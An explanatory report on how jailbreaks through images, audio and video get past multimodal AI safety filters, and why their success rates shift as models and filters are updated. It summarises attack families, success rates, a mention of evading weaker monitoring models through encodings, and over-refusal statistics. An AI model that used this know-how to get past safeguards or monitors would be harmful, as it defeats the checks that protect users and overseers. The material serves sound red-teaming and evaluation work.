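# Re-testing AI safety filters against image, audio and video attacks as models change

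## What are safety filters, and how are they attacked through images, sound and video?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than text. It may answer a question about a photograph, reply to a spoken request or draw a picture from a description. Companies that offer such models use two kinds of protection to stop them from fulfilling some requests, such as those for weapons instructions or sexual images of real people. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline. A safety filter is a separate classifier or model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those that break the rules. Jailbreaks are inputs meant to get past both protections. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

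Developers often change the model, its training and the filters around it, so an attack that failed last month may work today, or the reverse. Test results therefore become outdated, and testers have to repeat their tests. Interpreting a repeated test requires some knowledge of the safeguards between a request and an answer.

### One request, several checks

The image generator in ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI, its developer, has described its safeguards in two system cards, which are documents that report a model's safety tests and safeguards. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) dates from April, and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) followed in September. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician and asks for an edit that the rules forbid.

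The request is first checked before it reaches the image generator. In April, this check used a set of text classifiers, which are programs that sort text as allowed or forbidden. The September card describes policy checks run by a large language model at the same stage. If the check finds a violation, the request is blocked.

A second check covers everything that goes into the generator, both pictures and words. For this, OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, a multimodal model trained to reason about its content policies. The September version also analyzes the uploaded picture and the prompt together. This matters in the case of the politician because the photograph and the words may each be harmless, and only the combination reveals the purpose.

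The next safeguard is the model's own training. A model that answers in text would typically refuse a forbidden request. For the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, OpenAI trained the model to turn the request into a permissible picture instead. The finished image goes back to the safety reasoning model, which can still block it before it reaches the user.

The last layer deals with accounts, and OpenAI describes it mainly for biological misuse. Automated systems and human reviewers examine past conversations, using the image check results as one of their signals, and OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. A tester who sends a single request and records the answer learns nothing about this layer.

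The layers overlap a good deal. In OpenAI's April test, the prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of the rule-breaking images, the image check alone 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. An outside tester who gets no picture often cannot tell which layer blocked it. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, had the same problem with models that answer in text. One of their attack families succeeded on about four in five requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and on at most one in fifty to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could not rule out that something outside Claude had intercepted the requests.

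### Models that answer and models that draw

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, a survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), separates models that turn any input into text from models that turn it into pictures or video (some newer systems do both). A model that answers in text has an encoder, which converts the image or sound into numbers, and a connecting piece, which translates those numbers into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer. Developers usually use a language model that they have already trained on text.

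Safety training is commonly strongest for text (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*), so attackers can try the same harmful request through images or sound. When a multimodal model responds in text, defenders can still use a text filter to check its output, whichever channel the attack came through.

Image generators reverse this problem. The request is usually text, which a text filter can check, but the harmful content is in the picture, which a text filter can't read. Training a model to refuse text requests isn't enough either. In the experiments in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), a model trained this way could still draw the unwanted content. An image generator therefore needs filters that can judge images, and some filters that accept images do this badly. *SingGuard* (2026) compares several on images with no accompanying text. Meta's Llama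 Guard 3 Vision scored 0.0025 at detecting weapons, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

### The attack families

Many well-known filters check only text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) lists WildGuard, ShieldGemma and the early Llama Guard models as examples. Newer filters such as Llama Guard 4 also check images, and in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that covers text, images, video and audio. What a text-only filter misses depends on whether the harmful content is in the text, images, video or audio.

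Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* They gave each of 472 harmful intents to ten models with downloadable weights, using different combinations of picture and typed question. One question type was a fixed, neutral question about the picture. GPT-4o labelled every answer as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused, for five of the ten models.

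| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmless image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful text in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 90.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 99.8 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 94.2 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 77.3 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

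Testers pair a harmful question with a harmless image mostly as a control. The text filter receives the whole harmful request, so a failure points to that filter or to the refusal training and has little to do with the image. Chen and colleagues used this control to show that the content of the image matters. On GPT-4o, 1.3% of their 313 harmful requests succeeded as text alone, none succeeded with an unrelated harmless image, and 28.4% succeeded with one kind of attack image.

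When the harmful words are inside the image, a text-only filter receives only an innocent sentence and lets it through. This family of attacks tests whether the input filter can read text in images, and whether refusal training carries over to words the model has to decipher from them. Refusal training often does carry over, and the ten models refused 61% to 100% of these requests. Li and colleagues think deciphering the text triggers the same refusal mechanism as typed text. But the success rate depends heavily on the target model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the plainest version of the attack, words on an empty background, never succeeded against GPT-4o, while it succeeded 13% of the time against Qwen3-VL-8B and 73% against GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. All of these are small or older models, so the rates are weak evidence about the best current systems.

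A text-only filter cannot detect an attack that pairs a harmful picture with a neutral question. That leaves an image filter or the model's own reaction to the picture. This reaction is weaker and less consistent, with refusal rates ranging from 10% to 93%. Li and colleagues looked for a reason inside the models. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, that clearly reduced refusals when silenced. For harmful pictures, they found between zero and nine, and silencing those had no systematic effect. What the models have learned about dangerous images seems to be scattered across neurons, which would fit the pattern that refusals depend mostly on the text.

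Some attacks combine inputs that are each harmless alone. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, in which a safe text and a safe image together invite an unsafe answer. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) extends the idea to several harmless images. Even an accurate filter will pass all of these inputs if it checks each one separately, a gap OpenAI addresses by analysing the picture and prompt together. Because a model can do well on one combination of safe and unsafe text and image and badly on another, *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses different benchmarks to cover the combinations.

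In another kind of attack, a program alters an image's pixels step by step, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model's behaviour shifts. The attack targets the encoder and the refusal training behind it. A text filter may still catch the harmful request if the attacker also types it, but if the text is generic and the altered image carries the intent, the filter has nothing harmful to detect and a human reviewer would see an ordinary picture. Some of these images are universal jailbreaks, meaning that one technique works across many kinds of harmful request on a given model. The most direct methods need access to the model's internals, which limits them to open models. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that images made on an open model transfer very poorly to closed ones.

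Speech can carry a harmful request in the words, the voice or the sound signal. Some systems process speech directly without producing a transcript, so a text filter on the input has nothing to inspect. Even a perfect transcript would leave out accent and emotion, which can affect whether an attack succeeds. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, turned 100 harmful requests into speech and played them to ten open models. When the requests were spoken plainly, 7.1% succeeded. Wrapping the request in a story raised this to 37.6%. Varying the language and the manner of speaking (accent, emotion, age, speed) raised it to 45.8%, though this figure counts a request as a success if any one of several versions worked.

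A filter that inspects single frames of a video can miss an action that only makes sense across many of them, and a text filter misses whatever the video shows. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,132 ten-second clips with two questions each, one openly harmful and one that looked harmless but referred to the clip. The harmless-looking questions drew forbidden answers more often, 67.2% of the time on average across 24 models.

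Researchers have studied these channels very unevenly. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involve images or video and only nine involve audio; four target video specifically. Text can also be the weaker channel. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) tested attacks meant to extract personal data from two models. Gemini 3 Flash revealed the data in 89.6% of cases when it came as plain text and in 60.6% when it came in an image, and GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern at lower rates. The test used only 48 text cases and covered one narrow kind of harm, but it is a reason to measure each channel instead of assuming which is weakest.

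### How testers score an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. As a formula:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, p_i)$$

Here *n* is the number of attacks, *pᵢ* is the harmful request behind attack *i*, and *rᵢ* is the system's response. *J* is the judge, the person or program that decides whether the attack succeeded. It gives 1 if the response fulfills the request and 0 if it does not. With 28 successes in 100 attacks, the ASR is 0.28, or 28%.

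Most judges today are language models. The one that Chen and colleagues used first decides whether the answer is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. It converts the result to a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 or more counts as success. Such a judge is a substitute for an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks the policy, and it makes mistakes. It also matters what *rᵢ* is, because a tester who runs a bare model on a private computer measures only refusal training, while one who uses the finished product measures the whole stack.

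Testers can replay a fixed attack set unchanged on each version of a system, which makes versions easier to compare. OpenAI did this for Images 2.5 and limits its findings to "a fixed adversarial test set" and the configurations it evaluated. Testers can also use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the input based on how the defence responded. These come closer to what a determined person would do.

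A system can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so ASR means little unless overblocking, the refusal of harmless requests, is measured too. Feng and colleagues measure overblocking as the benign refusal rate, the share of harmless requests refused. With no added defence, the ten audio models they tested refused 17.1% of harmless requests, and harmful requests succeeded 24.5% of the time on average across plain speech and five kinds of attack. An audio filter lowered the success rate to 16.5% but raised refusals of harmless requests to 30.7%. An added safety instruction lowered the success rate to 6.4% but raised those refusals to 46.1%.

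Attaching a blank image to a harmless request can also cause overblocking. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked four commercially hosted models harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy or self-harm, with and without a blank white image. The image raised refusals from 12% to 63% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 34 and 23 points on two other models, but barely changed them on the fourth. It also lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5 to 18 points, so a test that tracked only ASR would have shown an improvement.

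### What can change behind the same product name

A provider can retrain the model or the filters, rewrite the policy that a filter applies, or move the moderation threshold, which is the score at which a filter blocks content. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Chouldechova and colleagues treat that prompt as part of the system under test, along with settings such as the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. How the service resizes uploaded images or transcribes speech can also matter. A provider can make any of these changes without renaming the product or telling its users.

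OpenAI announced its new prompt checks in a system card. It also reports that it has "continuously improved" its safety classifier and policies, but gives no dates or version numbers for those changes. Someone who tested the product in May and again in July could not have told from the card whether the filter had changed. An unchanged system can also give different answers to the same input. Zhang and colleagues found that the hosted models they tested varied from run to run even at temperature zero, and none of the providers they used let them fix the random seed, the starting number that would make a run repeatable.

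## Why does an attack work better or worse after a model is updated?

An update often changes several safeguards at once, and providers rarely tell outsiders which. Most firm evidence about causes therefore comes from open models, where researchers can change one part, leave the rest alone and repeat the same attacks. Those experiments show what a given change can do, but researchers can usually only infer whether it explains a particular jump in attack success on a commercial product.

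### Patched attacks and moved thresholds

The most obvious cause is that the developer has seen the attack and added examples of it to the model's refusal training or to a filter's training data. Retraining only the filter is quicker because the model stays as it is. According to *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), prompts that once got past commercial image generators often stop working because providers patch them out.

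The results of a January 2026 test of seven models, then among the most capable, fit this. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that text attacks built on fixed templates had limited success, which they attribute to better detection of harmful intent. Attacks that adapted over several turns kept working. Two of the seven models generate images, and both produced harmful pictures more often under a newer attack method than under an older one. For Google's Nano Banana Pro, the older method succeeded on 2% to 4% of requests, depending on the type of content, and the newer one on 25% to 33%. But the researchers tested each model only once, and the newer image attack may have been stronger from the start.

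The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, sees more than most outsiders because it works with developers when it tests their safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, links improvements in some safeguards to new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for universal jailbreaks. It does not separate the effects of the three.

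A provider can also stop attacks it has never seen by lowering the moderation threshold. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an open image generator, FLUX.2-klein-9B, behind OpenAI's moderation classifier and changed only the score at which the output filter blocked an image. At the permissive setting, 0.85, the filter blocked only images with high scores for sexual content. At the strict setting, 0.05, a low score was enough to block an image. They tested the system with prompts from two attack generators, which are programs trained to write requests that get past safeguards. Both were trained at the permissive setting, where they succeeded 8.3% and 13.0% of the time. At the strict setting, both success rates fell to 0%.

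The image generator never changed, but a tester who saw only the success rates might have concluded that it had become much safer. Loosening the setting would have made the attacks work again, even if the attacker had tried nothing new. Training the two programs from scratch at the strict setting didn't help, because almost none of their attempts succeeded and they had nothing to learn from.

The exact percentages may be inaccurate because an AI judge scored the pictures, and human reviewers had confirmed only 51% to 68% of the nudity images it flagged on four commercial generators. The zeros also do not prove that the strict setting is secure, since the researchers' own method, which searches for new approaches, still got past commercial generators on up to 13% of prompts.

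Strict settings block some harmless content, and strict refusal training has the same problem. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a measurement by Rong and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model. The model refused 21% of the harmless requests in one benchmark before extra safety training, and 95% after training on a common safety dataset. A developer could hardly release such a model without loosening it, and some old attacks would probably start working when it did. That last step is an inference from the developer's incentives.

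Even a small edit to the system prompt can change which requests a model refuses. In their study of blank images, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash harmless questions on sensitive subjects, with no picture attached. Adding one neutral sentence that told the model to respond to the text raised refusals by 10 percentage points. Telling models to ignore a blank image reduced the overblocking that the image had caused by 6 to 12 percentage points on three of the four hosted models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the blank image alone had made no difference, the instruction raised refusals from 15% to 47%. The experiment measured only harmless requests, so it doesn't show how much the same edits would change attack success. But a provider that rewords its system prompt could change both attack success and refusals of harmless requests without retraining the model.

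### What training on images and sound does to refusals

Developers usually build a multimodal model from a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. They then train it on images, which can weaken its refusals even when nothing in the new data is harmful.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, tested this on LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, a small Meta language model with strong refusal training. They removed every example that a text or image classifier flagged as unsafe, trained the model on the rest, and tested it before and after training. They also tried two repairs, mixing safety examples into the image training and adding a separate round of safety training afterwards. The table gives percentages.

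| Version of the model | Text attacks that succeed | Image attacks that succeed | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before image training | 10.4 | not applicable | 68.0 |
| After image training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Safety examples mixed into image training | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 |
| Separate safety training afterwards | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 |

The original model was extremely cautious and refused about two thirds of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so part of the change is that the model became less cautious overall. Its other language abilities barely changed. Mixing in safety examples nearly eliminated the image attacks but left most of the text attacks working, so re-testing only the image channel would have made the problem look fixed. The separate round fixed both channels, but the model went back to refusing too many harmless questions, and its average score on tests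 of image understanding fell from 64.3% to 42.3%.

Safety training on text alone did little to stop image attacks. On a second model, Tulu-2, it lowered the success rate of text attacks from 64.7% to 40.9%, but that of image attacks only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Preference training with image examples lowered the rates to 19.5% for text attacks and 14.0% for image attacks. Both models are small and date from 2023, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current products. The experiment establishes the direction of the effect and rules out harmful training data as a necessary cause.

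Researchers give two accounts of what happens inside the model. Lee and colleagues found that image training substantially altered the weights in the layers that matter most for safety, which suggests that the model partly loses its ability to refuse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, argue that the model can still refuse but that pictures fail to trigger the refusals. They presented each of 972 harmful requests as text alone and as text with an image. The refusal rate was 22 to 41 points lower with the image on all six models they tested. It also fell on two newer commercial models, from 83% to 57% on GPT-5.4-mini and from 69% to 47% on Gemini-3-Flash. Two AI judges agreed that at least 97% of the pairs had the same intent, so weaker requests can't explain most of the gap.

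To find the cause, the researchers compared the activity inside four open models when each refused a harmful text and when it answered a harmless one. The difference gives a direction, and shifting the activity far enough along it makes the model refuse. When they applied this shift to harmless requests with images, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. Shifts of the same size in the opposite direction or at a right angle produced refusal rates of 0% to 18%. The refusal mechanism therefore still worked with images, but harmful image requests mostly didn't move the activity far enough to trigger it. On Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful texts passed the point where refusal begins, compared with only 43% of the versions with images.

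The two accounts can both be true. Text attacks also became more successful in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which a failure to recognize pictures would not explain. The difference matters for re-testing because refusal behavior that a model still has but isn't using is easy to restore. The *MMAligner* training, which moves harmful image requests past the existing boundary, raised the average refusal rate to 99% on the four open models and reduced usefulness by less than 2%. An update of this kind could make most of an image attack set ineffective in one release. It would not necessarily help when the harm exists only in the picture, which the method does not cover.

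*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also finds that refusal directions learned from text carry over to other inputs, but warns of the opposite error, in which the mere presence of an image can make a model more likely to refuse a harmless request. The blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this effect varies between models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a blank image raised refusals of harmless requests by about 30 points in three separate runs, with no filter in the system. It had no such effect on three other open models, and on two it lowered refusals. A provider that replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often its system refuses image requests compared with text requests.

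The damage is easier to locate in audio models, because developers normally freeze the audio encoder during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples), so any change must occur in the language model. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three open audio models on only harmless recordings. Before fine-tuning, spoken harmful requests from one benchmark succeeded less than 8% of the time on each model. Afterwards, the success rate rose to 87% in the worst case.

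The attack success rate depended heavily on which recordings were used for fine-tuning. Kimi-Audio started at 4.6%. Fine-tuning on a random quarter of one dataset gave 5.4%, a random half gave 2.9% and a random three quarters gave 32.7%. The 87% success rate came from the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests, although every recording in it was innocent. On another model, the sound of the voice mattered more than the words. The fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally, but they no longer refused the harmful ones. Roh and colleagues could bring the success rate back to near zero by adding a safety instruction to the system prompt or by choosing training data far from harmful content. A company that fine-tunes an open audio model on its own recordings risks weakening its refusals even if it doesn't change any safeguards, and a text-only regression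 test could miss the damage.

### New tasks and uneven coverage

An update can also add an ability that the safety training never covered, such as visual grounding, in which a user names something and the model marks where it is in a picture. The model answers with coordinates, so training it to refuse in conversation may not make it refuse these requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* compares visual grounding with answering questions about pictures, using the same kind of unsafe material for both. In one domain, models refused 78.0% of requests to answer a question about a picture but only 9.7% of requests to locate something in it. In a second domain, the figures were 88.8% and 15.0%.

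Fine-tuning raised refusals on the locating task to 96.5% and 92.8%. One version of the training for Qwen3-VL-8B contained no examples of refusing questions about pictures, but the model still refused more of them afterwards in all three domains tested. So an attack on one task may stop working because the developer repaired refusals on another. This study measured the gap and the repair directly. Commercial providers plausibly release new input or output types in the same unfinished state, but the experiment cannot establish that they do.

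Ma and colleagues tested seven models and found that finished products protect some channels better than others. They applied 30 text attacks to 100 harmful requests and also used three existing sets of combined image-and-text attacks. The table gives percentages for the five models that answer in text.

| Model | Text attacks: answers judged safe | Text attacks: requests that withstood all 30 | Image attacks: answers judged safe |
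|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3 | 6 | 97.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46.4 | 4 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.2 | 2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.4 | 0 | 78.9 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31.4 | 0 | 58.7 |

These results don't prove that image input is safer than text, because the two sets of attacks were different. The text attacks included methods that adapt to the model's replies, while the image attacks came ready-made from public benchmarks, and Ma and colleagues left out image attacks that query the target repeatedly. The models' rankings within each column can still be compared. Grok ranked second against text attacks and fourth against image attacks, and Qwen3-VL ranked the reverse, so a customer who switched between them would gain protection against one type of attack and lose it against the other.

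Results also varied within a single channel. On the *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* benchmark, which pairs a harmless picture with harmless text that becomes dangerous in combination, all five models gave safe answers at least 87% of the time. On a benchmark of harmful memes, the share of safe answers ranged from 55% to 89%. How the two image generators compared depended on the subject. Under the newer attack method, ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 produced harmful images for 12% of nudity requests and Nano Banana Pro for 25%; for hate requests, the rates were 84% and 33%.

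AISI found similar unevenness in its own tests and attributes it mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences and where it applies them. Some monitoring models cover only one type of misuse, such as biological weapons. An update that adds such a model may greatly change the results for that type of misuse but not for requests for sexual or violent pictures.

### When the model outgrows its filter

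A more capable model can read text that an older one could not, such as small, rotated or blurred words in a picture. An attack that used to fail because the model never understood the request may then succeed. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (2026) offers indirect evidence for this. It measures the distance between a picture of some words and the words themselves in an embedding, the numerical form in which an AI model represents its inputs. The greater the distance, the less often the attack worked, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. How legible the text is to the model is therefore a strong predictor of whether the attack works. However, the paper compares renderings of the text, not successive versions of a model, so it is still an inference that a particular product became easier to attack because it learned to read better.

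Better reading of text in images can also help the defence, since refusal training often carries over to words that a model reads in an image. The balance differs by model. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that on GPT-4o, typed attacks were about five times as effective as the same kind of attack in an image. On Claude they were about twice as effective, and on Qwen3-VL and Mistral the two were about equally effective. An update that improves reading could therefore raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on whether the model's refusals improve as well.

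A filter may not improve when the model it guards does. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) points out that a filter has to run on less computing power than the model, since otherwise the provider could use the filter as the model. If the provider upgrades only the model, there will be more inputs that the model understands and the filter doesn't. AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. The same would apply to a picture containing handwriting that the new model can read but the old image filter can't.

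AISI tested whether more capable models are harder to attack overall, as they might be if they recognize harmful purposes better, and found only a very weak relation. It used data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the average success rate of the attacks. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relation with GPQA score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success.

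This result concerns agents rather than image or audio attacks, and it compares different models rather than successive versions of one. Capability may still have an effect, because better recognition and a wider gap between model and filter could partly cancel each other out. Even so, the result makes a higher benchmark score a poor reason to skip a regression test. AISI attributes robustness mostly to how much a developer invests in building and testing its safeguards.

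### Adding up the layers

Most products have several safeguards in a row, so a change in one does not translate directly into a change in the final success rate. Take an invented system with an input filter, a model with refusal training and an output filter. The input filter misses 20% of attacks, the model complies with 10%, and the output filter misses 30%. If the three act independently, the overall rate is the product:

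$$\text{ASR} = 0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.006 = 0.6\%$$

If an update makes the model more helpful and it now complies with 30% of attacks, the rate triples to 1.8%. If the provider also improves the input filter so that it misses only 5%, the rate drops to 0.45%. The figures per 1,000 attacks are as follows.

| System | Pass the input filter | Model complies | Pass the output filter | ASR |
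|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 200 | 20 | 6 | 0.6% |
| More compliant model | 200 | 60 | 18 | 1.8% |
| More compliant model and better input filter | 50 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.45% |

The final system is safer than the original, although the model inside it is three times as likely to comply. Accurate tests would therefore show a serious decline in safety for the bare model and an improvement for the whole product.

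Real layers are not independent, however. A disguise that gets a request past the input filter may also get it past the refusal training, and an output filter built on similar data may miss the same attacks. In OpenAI's April figures for its image generator, the prompt check alone missed 22.8% of rule-breaking images and the image check alone missed 12.7%. If the misses were unrelated, both checks together would have missed 2.9%, but they missed 3.9%, about a third more.

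The correct formula replaces each layer's general miss rate with its rate on the attacks that actually reach it:

$$\text{ASR} = P(I) \times P(C \mid I) \times P(O \mid I, C)$$

Here *I* means that an attack passes the input filter, *C* that the model complies and *O* that the answer passes the output filter. The vertical bar means "given that". In the original system, the model complies with 100 of 1,000 attacks when there is no input filter. If all 100 are among the 200 that the input filter misses, and the output filter still misses 30% of the resulting answers, then 30 attacks succeed, or 3%. This is five times the simple estimate. If the output filter misses all the resulting answers, all 100 attacks succeed, or 10%. If the weaknesses never overlap, no attacks succeed. The three separate rates are therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 0% to 10%.

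Overlap also affects how much a repair helps. In the last row of the table, the better input filter blocks 150 additional attacks. If the model would have declined 140 of those anyway, it complies with all 50 attacks that remain, and 15 of them pass the output filter. The rate is then 1.5% instead of 0.45%, so the new filter helps very little. Adaptive attackers make this worse because they keep revising an attack until it passes every layer, which selects for cases where all the layers fail together.

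Measuring only one layer of a model's defences can be misleading, as results for Seedream 4.5 show. Ma and colleagues sent it 100 requests for violent images with each of the two attack methods. The newer method produced more harmful images than the older one (19 compared with 16), even though the model refused 57 of the newer requests and only 7 of the older ones. The newer requests were easier for the model to detect, but those it did not refuse produced a harmful image 44% of the time, compared with 17% for the older method.

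### Finding the cause from outside

Developers can best find out which layer changed by recording which layer stopped each attack and, where possible, running some tests without the provider's filter. *ChannelGuard* (2026) recommends both after testing groups of language-model agents that pass messages to one another. Some attacks went straight to the model, while others went through tools or the agents' stored memory, where the application had its own checks. Direct attacks succeeded about one time in three against GPT-5 behind a filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and about four times in five against models with no such filter. The success rate of attacks through tools and memory could stay near zero even without the filter, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have missed the difference. *ChannelGuard* calls protection that comes only from the model "borrowed", because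 it may disappear when the model changes.

Outside researchers can occasionally tell whether an effect comes from the model or from the service around it. Gemma 3 12B is an open model that is also available through a commercial host, so Zhang and colleagues ran their blank-image test on both the host's version and their own copy. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 points in any condition, so the host's software is unlikely to have caused the effect. Outsiders can't make this comparison for closed models like GPT-5.2 because they can't run their own copy.

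The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Researchers have directly shown the effects of a moved threshold, of image and audio training, and of a task without its own safety training, though mostly on small open models. The evidence for patched attacks in commercial products comes largely from what testers and AISI report from working with them. Two other claims, that better reading revives old attacks and that filters fall behind upgraded models, are reasonable extrapolations but still need testing on successive versions of the same product. When an attack's success rate on a closed product changes and the provider doesn't explain why, a tester can say that the system's behaviour changed, and often in which channel, but usually not what caused it.

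## When can success rates measured on different dates be compared?

Suppose a tester records an attack success rate of 5% in May and 12% in September. Before looking for a cause, the tester has to show that the system changed and the test did not. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them, including in well-known papers. Most of their examples compare two attacks or two systems. Comparisons between dates have the same problems and some extra ones, because the judge, the rules and the product can all change between rounds.

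### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors want to know what this implies for future patients, so they treat the two percentages as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. Nobody would compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

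An ASR is also an estimate. The quantity behind it is the attack success probability:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(\tau(P)),\, P) = 1\,\right]$$

Here *P* is a harmful request, and 𝒟 describes which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. *τ* is what the attack does to the request, such as turning it into a picture. *L* is the system with all its settings, and *s* is an ideal expert's ruling, which is 1 if the answer breaks the rules and 0 if not. A threat model fixes these choices by specifying what counts as success, which requests are in scope, and what the attacker knows and may do.

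Testers have no access to 𝒟 or *s*, so they use a finite list of requests in place of 𝒟 and a judge, *J*, in place of *s*. Two ASRs are therefore comparable when two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning that it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate. The second is measurement validity, meaning that the list and the judge measure those quantities accurately. A larger sample does not help if either condition fails.

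Conceptual coherence can break over time even if nobody changes the test. OpenAI has changed its usage policy several times since another research group built a set of 160 harmful requests from the policies of OpenAI and other providers. To check that set, Chouldechova and colleagues had to use the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when it was built. If a policy changes between test rounds in May and September, and a tester judges each round by the policy then in force, *s* changes too, and the ASR can rise or fall even if the system gives identical answers. Judging both rounds by the same policy avoids this.

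The same set of requests shows how validity can fail. Of ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two clearly harmless. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If an updated model answers more of these requests, it may just be less overcautious.

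### One try or many

Many studies count a request as a success if any of several tries works. This makes the number of tries part of what the ASR estimates. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

because all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table shows how quickly this grows.

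| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. For the new attack, the researchers behind the comparison sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings and kept the highest-scoring of the 392. For the older attack, they sampled one answer. The new attack may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

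The number of tries can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that uses a fictional scenario. The rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could draw up to 25 answers and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When both could draw at most five, its success rate was 50 points lower. The researchers also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

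Repeating a request can produce apparent successes without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model. Their stricter judge found no successes in the main test, but when they sent each request 100 times, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, so the true share may be lower.

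A change in temperature can have a similar effect. On a larger version of Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but they gave others that had almost never succeeded a small chance, which was often enough for a success within 49 tries. If a provider changes its default temperature, a tester who uses many tries may therefore see a jump in the success rate that a tester who uses one try does not.

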